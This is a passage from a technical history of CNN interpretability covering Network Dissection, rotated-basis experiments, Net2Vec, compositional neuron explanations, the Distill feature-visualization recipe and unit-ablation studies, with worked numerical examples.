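"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first tested whether objects mattered to a scene-classification network's decisions. It used photographs in which people had outlined every object, and repeatedly removed the object whose loss least lowered the score of the correct scene, until the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore pictures.

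To see whether single units responded to objects, they had to know which part of a photograph excited a unit. A unit's receptive field is only the widest region that can affect it, and the region that does may be smaller. They measured it as follows:

1. Run 200,000 photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each, and cover a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels.
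3. Record how far each patch changes the activation, which gives a map of the positions that matter.
4. Centre each map on the position where the unit was most active, and average the maps.

| Layer of the scene network | Widest possible region | Average measured region |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 pixels | 17.8 pixels |
| Second pooling | 67 pixels | 37.4 pixels |
| Third convolution | 99 pixels | 52.1 pixels |
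| Fourth convolution | 131 pixels | 60.0 pixels |
| Fifth convolution, after pooling | 195 pixels | 72.0 pixels |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, with only the relevant regions visible. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%.

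In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though the latter had learned from object labels. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, simple elements, and colours.

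Zhou and colleagues compared two explanations for why units detected some objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most useful clue. Training on scene labels therefore seems to produce units for objects that help tell scenes apart, not just for common objects.

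### Network dissection

Naming units by hand takes too long for networks with thousands of them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the work by comparing each unit with Broden, a large set of labelled pixels. They built Broden from five existing datasets and merged the labels into 1,197 concepts.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
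| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to several categories. A pixel can also have several labels. For example, one on a black cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

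For each unit, the procedure needs only forward passes:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between neighbouring values. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the map is only 13 by 13.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
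5. For each concept, compute the same overlap score that Mahendran and Vedaldi used for hand-marked objects: the shared pixels divided by all pixels that are marked, labelled or both. Bau and colleagues add up the pixels over all relevant images before dividing.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a unit matches a concept, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A unit counts as a detector for the concept it matches best if the IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its units detect.

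### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit is active on 500 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 100 pixels belong to both. Together the two regions cover 500 + 2,000 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/2,400, or 0.042, which just passes the threshold. Yet 80% of the active pixels lie outside the concept, and the unit is inactive on 95% of the concept's pixels.

The threshold keeps such scores low. If the 500 active pixels are the top 0.5%, the images contain 100,000 pixels, and the concept covers 2% of them. Even if all of the active pixels lay inside the concept, the IoU would be only 0.25. If they were scattered at random, about 10 would fall inside it, for an IoU of 0.004. The unit in the example therefore overlaps with the concept ten times as much as chance would predict.

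A score just above the cutoff is evidence that the unit is associated with the concept. The word "detector" suggests that the unit's activity indicates the concept is present, which such a score is too weak to establish. Each label is also the best match among more than a thousand candidates, so some weak matches will be due to chance. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the labels of weakly matching units.

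The 0.5% threshold limits which concepts a unit can match. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold in a longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. At the tight setting, one unit matched "painting" and another matched "horse", but at looser settings the best match for both was "brown".

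### Layers, architectures and training tasks

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They tested only units that people had been able to name. The table combines the results with counts by type from Zhou, Bau and colleagues for the same network, an AlexNet trained on Places.

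| Layer | Units people could name | Colour or texture | Object | Part, material or scene | Human label accepted | Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 6 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 30 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 45 | 91% | 71% |

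The shift from colours and textures to objects agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus had seen in their projections. Dissection did best in the fifth layer, where its labels agreed with people's descriptions for 71% of 194 units. That is about 138 units, or a little over half the layer. Some disagreements were about wording, as when people called one fourth-layer unit "windows" and dissection labelled it "chequered".

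Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of different networks and found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet (also very deep), VGG, Inception V1 and AlexNet. They acknowledge that this count may favour large networks. When they divided it by the number of units, VGG came first. Tripling the width of AlexNet's fifth layer, from 256 to 768 units, also produced many more unique detectors, although accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more.

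Networks trained on Places had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Bau and colleagues also dissected networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it had never received a colour image.

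A network can also become more accurate while fewer of its units match named concepts. With batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy on Places rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell markedly.

A unit's label can change with further training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. In the fifth layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept and 117 changed. A unit for white dogs became one for waterfalls, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows. Of the units that changed, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour.

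### Are units special?

Matching units to concepts assumes that single units are the right things to label. A layer with 256 units has 256 axes in its activation space, but one can also measure activity along any other direction by taking a weighted combination of units. Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in the 2013 paper that described adversarial examples. They ranked held-out images by the activation of a single unit, then by the activation along a random direction, and looked at the top images in each ranking.

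The top images for individual units and for random directions both looked meaningful. On handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole and that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

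Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of a layer. For example, suppose one unit has an activation of 5 at lamps and 0 at beds, and another has the reverse. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces their activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2.

| | Activation at a lamp | Activation at a bed |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 5 | 0 |
| Second unit | 0 | 5 |
| First rotated axis | 3.5 | 3.5 |
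| Second rotated axis | −3.5 | 3.5 |

The first rotated axis no longer distinguishes lamps from beds, while the second still picks out beds. The rotation loses no information, because turning the axes back restores the original activations exactly. If f(x) is the layer's output, g the rest of the network and Q the rotation, then

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ · Q f(x)),

where Qᵀ undoes Q. A network that begins its later layers with Qᵀ therefore gives the same answers as before.

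Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and smaller rotations removed fewer. If every direction were as interpretable as a unit, the number of detectors should have stayed about the same.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the rotation on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, ten times each. The number of detectors dropped in both, so the choice of training data doesn't explain the conflict with Szegedy and colleagues.

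The two teams applied different tests. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a few top images had anything in common, and gave no counts. Dissection requires one listed concept to match the top 0.5% of activations across a whole dataset. In the two-unit case, suppose a few unusual lamps gave the first unit an activation of 9. Those lamps would be the top images for the first rotated axis, making it look like a lamp detector even though it responds equally to ordinary lamps and beds. In a real network, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a random combination of units whose top images consistently showed heads, but whose IoU with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

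Dissection may also exaggerate the difference between units and rotated axes. A direction that responds to a loop at the lower left of a digit has a clear meaning but no label in Broden, so the count may miss meaningful directions among the rotated axes. *Feature Visualization* takes a position between the two, reporting from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units.

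The ReLU acts on each unit separately, which is one reason to expect units to differ from other directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls axes that the architecture distinguishes in this way a "privileged basis". Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the axes rotate more easily during training, which would explain the missing detectors.

### Combining units

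The rotation experiment compares units only with random directions, so a direction chosen for a particular concept might still do better than any unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such directions. They argued that a network may have to represent far more concepts than a layer has channels, so it must combine channels to represent at least some of them.

For each of 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, they trained one weight per channel to predict which pixels show the concept:

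M(x) = σ(Σ w(k) · 1[a(k) > T(k)]).

Here 1[…] is 1 where channel k exceeds its top-0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with values above ½ are labeled as the concept. Setting all weights but one to zero gives the single-unit method of dissection, apart from small details.

Fong and Vedaldi compared combinations of channels with the best single channel on held-out images, because a combination will almost always do at least as well on the images used to fit it. The combination matched or beat the best single channel for 91.6% of the concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or very small objects. About 8 channels worked best for marking materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

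Many channels also responded to several concepts. One in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Network Dissection would label it only with the concept that had the highest IoU.

Both results are consistent with the rotation experiment, since random directions match named concepts less well than units do, while directions fitted to a concept usually match better. Single units still contributed a good deal to the fitted combinations. In the fifth layer, a channel's own IoU with a concept was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination for 82% of the concepts. But Fong and Vedaldi's method shows only that information about a concept is available in the layer, and the rest of the network may not combine the channels in the same way.

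They also objected to showing only the images that activate a channel most. The best single channel for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many photographs of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. They divided the remaining scores into tenths and chose examples from each. The combination of channels marked dogs sensibly in most of the tenths, but the single channel did so only in the higher ones.

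### Combining concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) still labeled single units, but allowed each label to be a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the unit in the earlier example, with 500 active pixels, also shares 150 of them with a second concept that covers 1,000 pixels and doesn't overlap with the first. The formula "first OR second" covers 3,000 pixels and shares 250 with the unit, so the IoU rises from 0.042 to 250/3,250, or 0.077.

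There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas started with single concepts and kept the ten best. They then repeatedly extended each formula by one concept and kept the ten best results, up to a length of ten concepts. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places.

The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, not far above the dissection cutoff, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Dissection labeled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that unit, which included pitches, courts and baseball grounds but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word.

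Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

| Type | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | towers, or bathrooms |
| Unrelated words with a common visual pattern | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for vertical rails |
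| A concept with exceptions | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

The vertical rails example shows that a formula can partly compensate for a missing label, but a person must still recognize what the listed things have in common. The division into 69% and 31% therefore depends on the inspectors' judgement. Longer formulas also fit better partly because the search has more options. Even with ten concepts, the average IoU is only 0.099, so most of the combined area is unmatched. Mu and Andreas attribute this to noisy activations, mistakes by the units or concepts missing from Broden.

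Mu and Andreas used the same 0.5% threshold as dissection, so their formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided a unit's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. Mu and Andreas's search also keeps only ten candidates at each step, so it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it.

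Dissection and compositional explanations both need images with labelled pixels, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, and can use only labelled concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of something a unit might detect without getting a label. Later methods avoid the fixed list by generating descriptions in free text. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also object that dissection equates matching a labelled concept with being understandable to people. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognize the concept, so researchers later used ablation to test whether it does.

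## 2017: The Distill method for feature visualization

Unlike network dissection, activation maximization doesn't need labelled concepts, but by 2017 its most natural-looking images came from trained generators. On 7 November 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in Distill to show that much simpler methods could also produce good images. They argued that poor images often resulted from optimization problems that standard techniques can solve.

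### Choosing what to maximize

| Objective | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activation at all positions |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer, as in DeepDream |
| Class score | The score of one class before the softmax |
| Class probability | The probability of one class after the softmax |

Most images in the article use the channel objective, which tends to fill the whole picture with copies of one pattern. The follow-up article *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that this happens because every pixel lies close to the centre of some position's receptive field. The neuron objective rewards the pattern in only one place. Olah and colleagues recommend it for module 4c of Inception V1, where the patterns become complex.

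To visualize classes, Olah and colleagues preferred optimizing scores to optimizing probabilities. They also tried the log probability, which is usually easier to optimize, but it seemed no better than the raw probability. The log probability had worked well in the Plug and Play method, which had a learned prior, and they agree that probabilities can be a sensible objective with such a prior.

### Causes, correlates and the strength of the prior

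Olah and colleagues preferred computed images to photographs partly because computed images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it, such as the lawn behind a dog. They also valued the method's flexibility, since it can show how an image would have to change to excite a second unit as well, or how a feature develops during training. Both are much harder to study with a fixed set of photographs.

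But high-frequency noise also causes high activations, so feature visualization needs a constraint on the image to exclude it. Olah and colleagues ordered the existing methods by how strong that constraint is.

| Method, from weakest to strongest constraint | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | Gradient ascent alone | Produces adversarial noise |
| Frequency penalization | Penalizes or blurs fine patterns | Also weakens genuine edges |
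| Transformation robustness | Shifts, turns or rescales the image at random before each step | Works best with a further restraint on high frequencies |
| Learned prior | Uses a model trained on real images | Can leave unclear what came from the network |
| Dataset examples | Selects real photographs | Include things that only accompany the cause |

Weakly constrained images are less likely to contain misleading correlates, but they may bear little resemblance to the images the network normally processes. More realistic images can bring the correlates back.

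Olah and colleagues used transformation robustness and combined it with a different way of storing the image.

### Storing the image as waves

Any image is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency 50, for example, rises and falls 50 times across the image. The Fourier transform converts pixels into Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and position of each wave, and the inverse transform converts them back. Gradient ascent can therefore adjust the coefficients instead of the pixels.

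Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so pixel values are strongly correlated. If this correlation is the same everywhere in the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. They still differ in size, because photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. Olah and colleagues therefore scaled the frequencies so that all had equal energy. Lucent, a later version of their code, by default divides each stored number θ by its frequency f to get the coefficient c:

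c(f) = θ(f) / f.

This scaling changes how fast each wave grows. Suppose the activation has a gradient of 1 with respect to the coefficients at frequencies 1 and 50. By the chain rule, the gradient for the stored number is 1/f, or 0.02 at frequency 50. Plain gradient ascent moves the stored number by the step size times this gradient, and the coefficient changes by 1/f of that movement. The coefficient at frequency 50 therefore changes 1/2,500 as much as the one at frequency 1.

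Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so a stored number with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. This removes one of the two factors of 50. The table uses their learning rate of 0.05.

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 50 | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
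| Gradient for the stored number | 1 | 0.02 | 1/50 |
| Plain ascent: change in the stored number | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1/50 |
| Plain ascent: change in the coefficient | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 1/2,500 |
| Adam: change in the stored number | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 1 |
| Adam: change in the coefficient | about 0.05 | about 0.001 | about 1/50 |

Under plain gradient ascent, the slowdown comes entirely from the scaling. An unscaled Fourier transform only rotates the axes of image space (apart from a constant factor), and this rotation doesn't change the path that plain gradient ascent takes. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly treats the unscaled and scaled versions as separate parameterizations and describes only the scaled one as favouring low frequencies.

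Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix of the colours into the product of a triangular matrix L and its transpose. The optimizer adjusts uncorrelated values u, which are multiplied by L to give the colours.

For example, if red and green each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the gradient is +1 for both colours, so that brightening the pixel increases the unit's activation. With a step size of 1, plain ascent on u raises both colours by 1.8. If the gradient is +1 for red and −1 for green, the same step raises red by only 0.2 and lowers green by 0.2. Brightness changes nine times as fast as the contrast between the two colours.

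### The recipe

The full procedure, with the initialization and the conversion to valid colours as in Lucent, runs as follows:

1. Fill the stored coefficients with random numbers that have a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Divide each one by its frequency, apply the inverse Fourier transform, and restore the colour correlations. Pass every value through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1.
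3. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
4. Shift it by a random amount of up to 16 pixels.
5. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
6. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
7. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
8. Crop the padding, run the image through the network and compute the objective.
9. Follow the gradient back to the stored coefficients and update them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
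10. Return to step 2 until the coefficients have had 2,560 updates.

The rotations and changes of size extend the principle of DeepDream's jitter, because a pattern that excites the unit only at one position, angle and size will score poorly in most random versions of the image. The tutorial for Lucid, the library that Olah and colleagues built for this work, includes runs that show how much the transformations reduce activation. For unit 476 in mixed4a, the objective after 512 steps reached 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a fuller set that allowed larger rotations and changes of size than the recipe above. These are single runs, but the differences are large. As with the fooling images, selecting for the highest activation would favor the least constrained picture.

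### A faster search or an image prior

Olah and colleagues described the change of coordinates as preconditioning, a standard way to make an optimization problem easier. They were unsure whether it was also a regularizer. A penalty on high frequencies changes the objective, and a generator restricts the search to images it can produce. Scaled Fourier coefficients leave the objective unchanged and can represent the same images as pixels, and a fine pattern still forms if the gradient consistently reinforces it.

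The objective's peaks therefore stay where they were, but the search may end at a different one. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this by minimizing (z² − 1)² for each of two numbers, x and y, which can each end at 1 or −1. If plain gradient descent starts at x = 0.5 and y = −0.1 and takes small steps, x ends at 1 and y at −1. If instead x = s + p and y = s + q, where s is shared, and gradient descent runs on s, p and q, both numbers end at 1, because the larger gradient for x raises s, which moves y above zero.

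Olah and colleagues had evidence for both views. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged and might eventually have reached the same result. But with all other regularizers turned off, the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it also affects which peak the search reaches.

The Lucid tutorial somewhat supports the first view. For unit 2 in mixed4a, optimizing pixels for 512 steps reached an objective of 809, while optimizing decorrelated Fourier coefficients for the same number of steps reached 1,191. A penalty would normally lower the activation, so the parameterization evidently helped the search. One run of each isn't enough to tell whether the pixel version would have caught up given more steps, or what its image would have looked like.

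In practice the method acts as a prior because the published images come from searches that researchers stopped after a fixed number of steps. Over 2,560 steps of about 0.05 each, a stored number can change by roughly 128. The coefficient at frequency 50 can then change by no more than about 2.6, compared with about 128 at frequency 1. A long enough search might remove this difference.

Later researchers describe the effect in both ways. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) calls it a lower effective learning rate for high frequencies, and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), which computes images to excite regions of the human brain, calls it a bias toward smooth patterns. However, according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, images made this way still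 contain much more high-frequency energy than photographs, and in deeper networks the noise eventually makes them impossible to interpret.

### Several images for one unit

To show the different things that activate a unit, Olah and colleagues computed several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had instead started from clusters of photographs.

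The diversity term reuses the matrix G from neural style transfer, which records how strongly each pair of channels activates together. With the matrix G(a) of each image a written out as a long list of numbers, the term is

C = −Σ G(a) · G(b) / (‖G(a)‖ ‖G(b)‖),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images a and b. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Four images with identical matrices give C = −12, because there are twelve ordered pairs. Making one image fainter would not help, since cosine similarity ignores overall size. The images have to excite different combinations of channels.

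The Lucid notebook optimizes four images together, with a weight of 100 on this term. It uses unit 9 in mixed5a, which responds to several kinds of ball.

Unit 143 in mixed4a shows how the diversity term can correct a wrong interpretation. The image made without the term contained two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but all had the texture of fur. Olah and colleagues therefore revised their interpretation to dog fur and checked it against photographs. The photographs broadly supported it, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to fur to activate the unit.

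The photographs were an independent check because they had played no part in making the images. This check was necessary because pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, or divide a category unnaturally. Someone studying the ball unit might want one picture of footballs and another of tennis balls, but nothing in the formula favours that division. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand the benefits of different diversity terms well.

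An image for a single position also doesn't show which of its parts matter. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by giving every pixel an adjustable opacity. At each step, the program places the image over a new random background and multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. Areas that contribute little to the activation should then become transparent.

### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

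For unit 55 in mixed4e, the diversity term produced some images of cats, some of foxes and some of car bodies. No obvious idea covers all three, so the unit is polysemantic. Fur and balls, by contrast, are coherent categories even when their members look different.

Olah and colleagues concluded from examples like this that "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". Even a complete set of images would leave the meaning of unit 55 ambiguous, because a high activation doesn't indicate which of the three is present, and identifying it would require information from other units.

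They therefore turned to other directions in activation space, chosen by arithmetic on units. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic, and gradually shifting the weight from one unit to another produced a series of intermediate images.

An image optimized for two units can be a compromise, because the units can't always reach their separate maxima in the same image. A notebook for Lucid combines a unit for large fluffy textures with one for artistic patterns. Optimized separately, they reached 791 and 1,147, which add up to 1,938, but the image optimized for both reached a total of only 1,273.

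These experiments covered a few units at a time, but a real image activates hundreds of directions at once. Olah and colleagues admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones existed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a later study of the same network, describes polysemantic units as a significant barrier to explaining it unit by unit. It reports that sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent activations using a few features from a large set, can split some of these units into simpler parts.

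### From textures to objects in Inception V1

Olah and colleagues published images of every channel in the nine Inception modules, with comments on each module.

| Module | What the images show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Simple textures, tiled across the picture | – |
| 3b | More complex but still local textures | – |
| 4a | A marked rise in complexity, with some parts of objects | Bookshelves, dog eyes |
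| 4b | Clearer parts of objects, with more context | Billiard balls, trees against the sky |
| 4c | Whole objects and scenes | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | More specific parts, and the first units for unrelated things | Dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | Particular species, and more units with several meanings | Turtle shells, cat fur |
| 5a | Specific subjects in pictures that are harder to interpret | Candles, traffic lights |
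| 5b | Mostly nonsensical collages | – |

Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* summarized the progression as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The earliest layers, before module 3a, respond to edges. The order agrees with Zeiler and Fergus's projections and with the counts from network dissection. Both used different methods on other networks, so the general progression is unlikely to result from the scaled Fourier coefficients or the random rotations.

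The descriptions of individual units have weaker support. Olah and colleagues assigned them by inspection and did not count how many units fitted each one. Some units responded to two kinds of object that share a visible element, such as sombreros and satellite dishes. The researchers were surprised that the turtle-shell unit also responded to fretted instruments. For modules 4d and 5b, they advised readers to also consult the diverse images and the photographs, so they did not regard the single picture as sufficient. They did not test whether the pictures helped anyone predict a unit's activation. Other researchers began testing this in 2020.

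The collages in module 5b could mean that its units have no separate meanings, which is how Olah and colleagues interpreted them, or that the method works badly this deep in the network. The layer as a whole does contain information about objects, because the network computes its class scores from the averages of these channels with only one more layer of weights.

Inception V1 may also be easier to study this way than other networks. In another Lucid notebook, the developers caution that the network's units are unusually meaningful, for reasons they did not know, and that other networks might require studying groups of units instead.

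In their conclusion, Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and proposed combining it with other tools. They listed three unsolved problems: how units interact, which units or directions are worth studying, and how to show all the facets of a feature.

### The Lucid library

Google announced the Lucid library in March 2018, together with notebooks that let readers reproduce the images in a web browser. Lucid separates the objective, the way of storing the image, and the transformations, which earlier code had often mixed together. A researcher can change one and keep the other two fixed, as in the comparison of pixels with Fourier coefficients.

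Lucid never supported version 2 of TensorFlow, the machine-learning library it depends on. The repository index Ecosyste.ms lists it as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Lucent provides the same method for PyTorch, another such library, and also uses Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours by default. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used Lucent to visualize directions that researchers had trained to represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse".

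The scaled Fourier coefficients are also still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies them to sparse-autoencoder features from a network that analyses microscope images of nerve cells. It adds a penalty on bright pixels to encourage dark backgrounds, which suit microscope images. A dark background in one of the resulting visualizations is therefore not evidence about the feature.

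## 2018 to 2020: Removing units to test whether they matter

A unit's visualization can look like a bed, and its activations can overlap heavily with pixels labelled "bed", without the network using the unit. Later layers may give it weights close to zero, or other units may supply the same information. Researchers can test whether the network depends on a unit by removing it, which is called ablation, and measuring how the network's accuracy changes.

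### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class. If μ(max) is the highest of these averages and μ(rest) is the mean across all other classes, the unit's class selectivity is

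(μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest)).

The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. The table shows the index for three invented units in a network with four classes.

| Unit | Dog | Cat | Car | Ship | μ(rest) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5 |
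| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (6 − 0)/(6 + 0) = 1 |

Unit B separates animals from vehicles, but it scores no higher than unit A. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index is an imperfect measure of information. They got similar results when they repeated their tests with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes.

### Selectivity and damage

They tested a small non-convolutional network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. They then computed the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error, which is 1 if ablating a more selective unit always raises the error more and −1 if it always raises the error less.

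The correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by removal was only 0.095 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. On ImageNet too, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that activation maximization may therefore be misleading. The second suggestion goes well beyond their data. Many images produced by activation maximization show fur, wheels or other features that several classes share, and a unit that responds to such a feature can have low class selectivity. They noted that they had not measured selectivity for features.

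In a follow-up, *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) also concluded that interpretable units are not critical to generalization, a network's ability to classify new images.

### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that generalize with networks that memorize. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorizing individual images. They then ablated more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on true labels. Adding random noise to all units gave the same result.

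They reasoned that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something the network needs.

The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and training data, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. For each of 192 other networks, Morcos and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of units removed. The area under this curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

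Networks that generalize well therefore depend less on any small group of units. This makes it harder to explain their overall accuracy one unit at a time, but a single unit may still matter for particular images.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy doesn't reflect most of the damage from removing a unit. They removed one unit, which responded to beds, from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 Places categories. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

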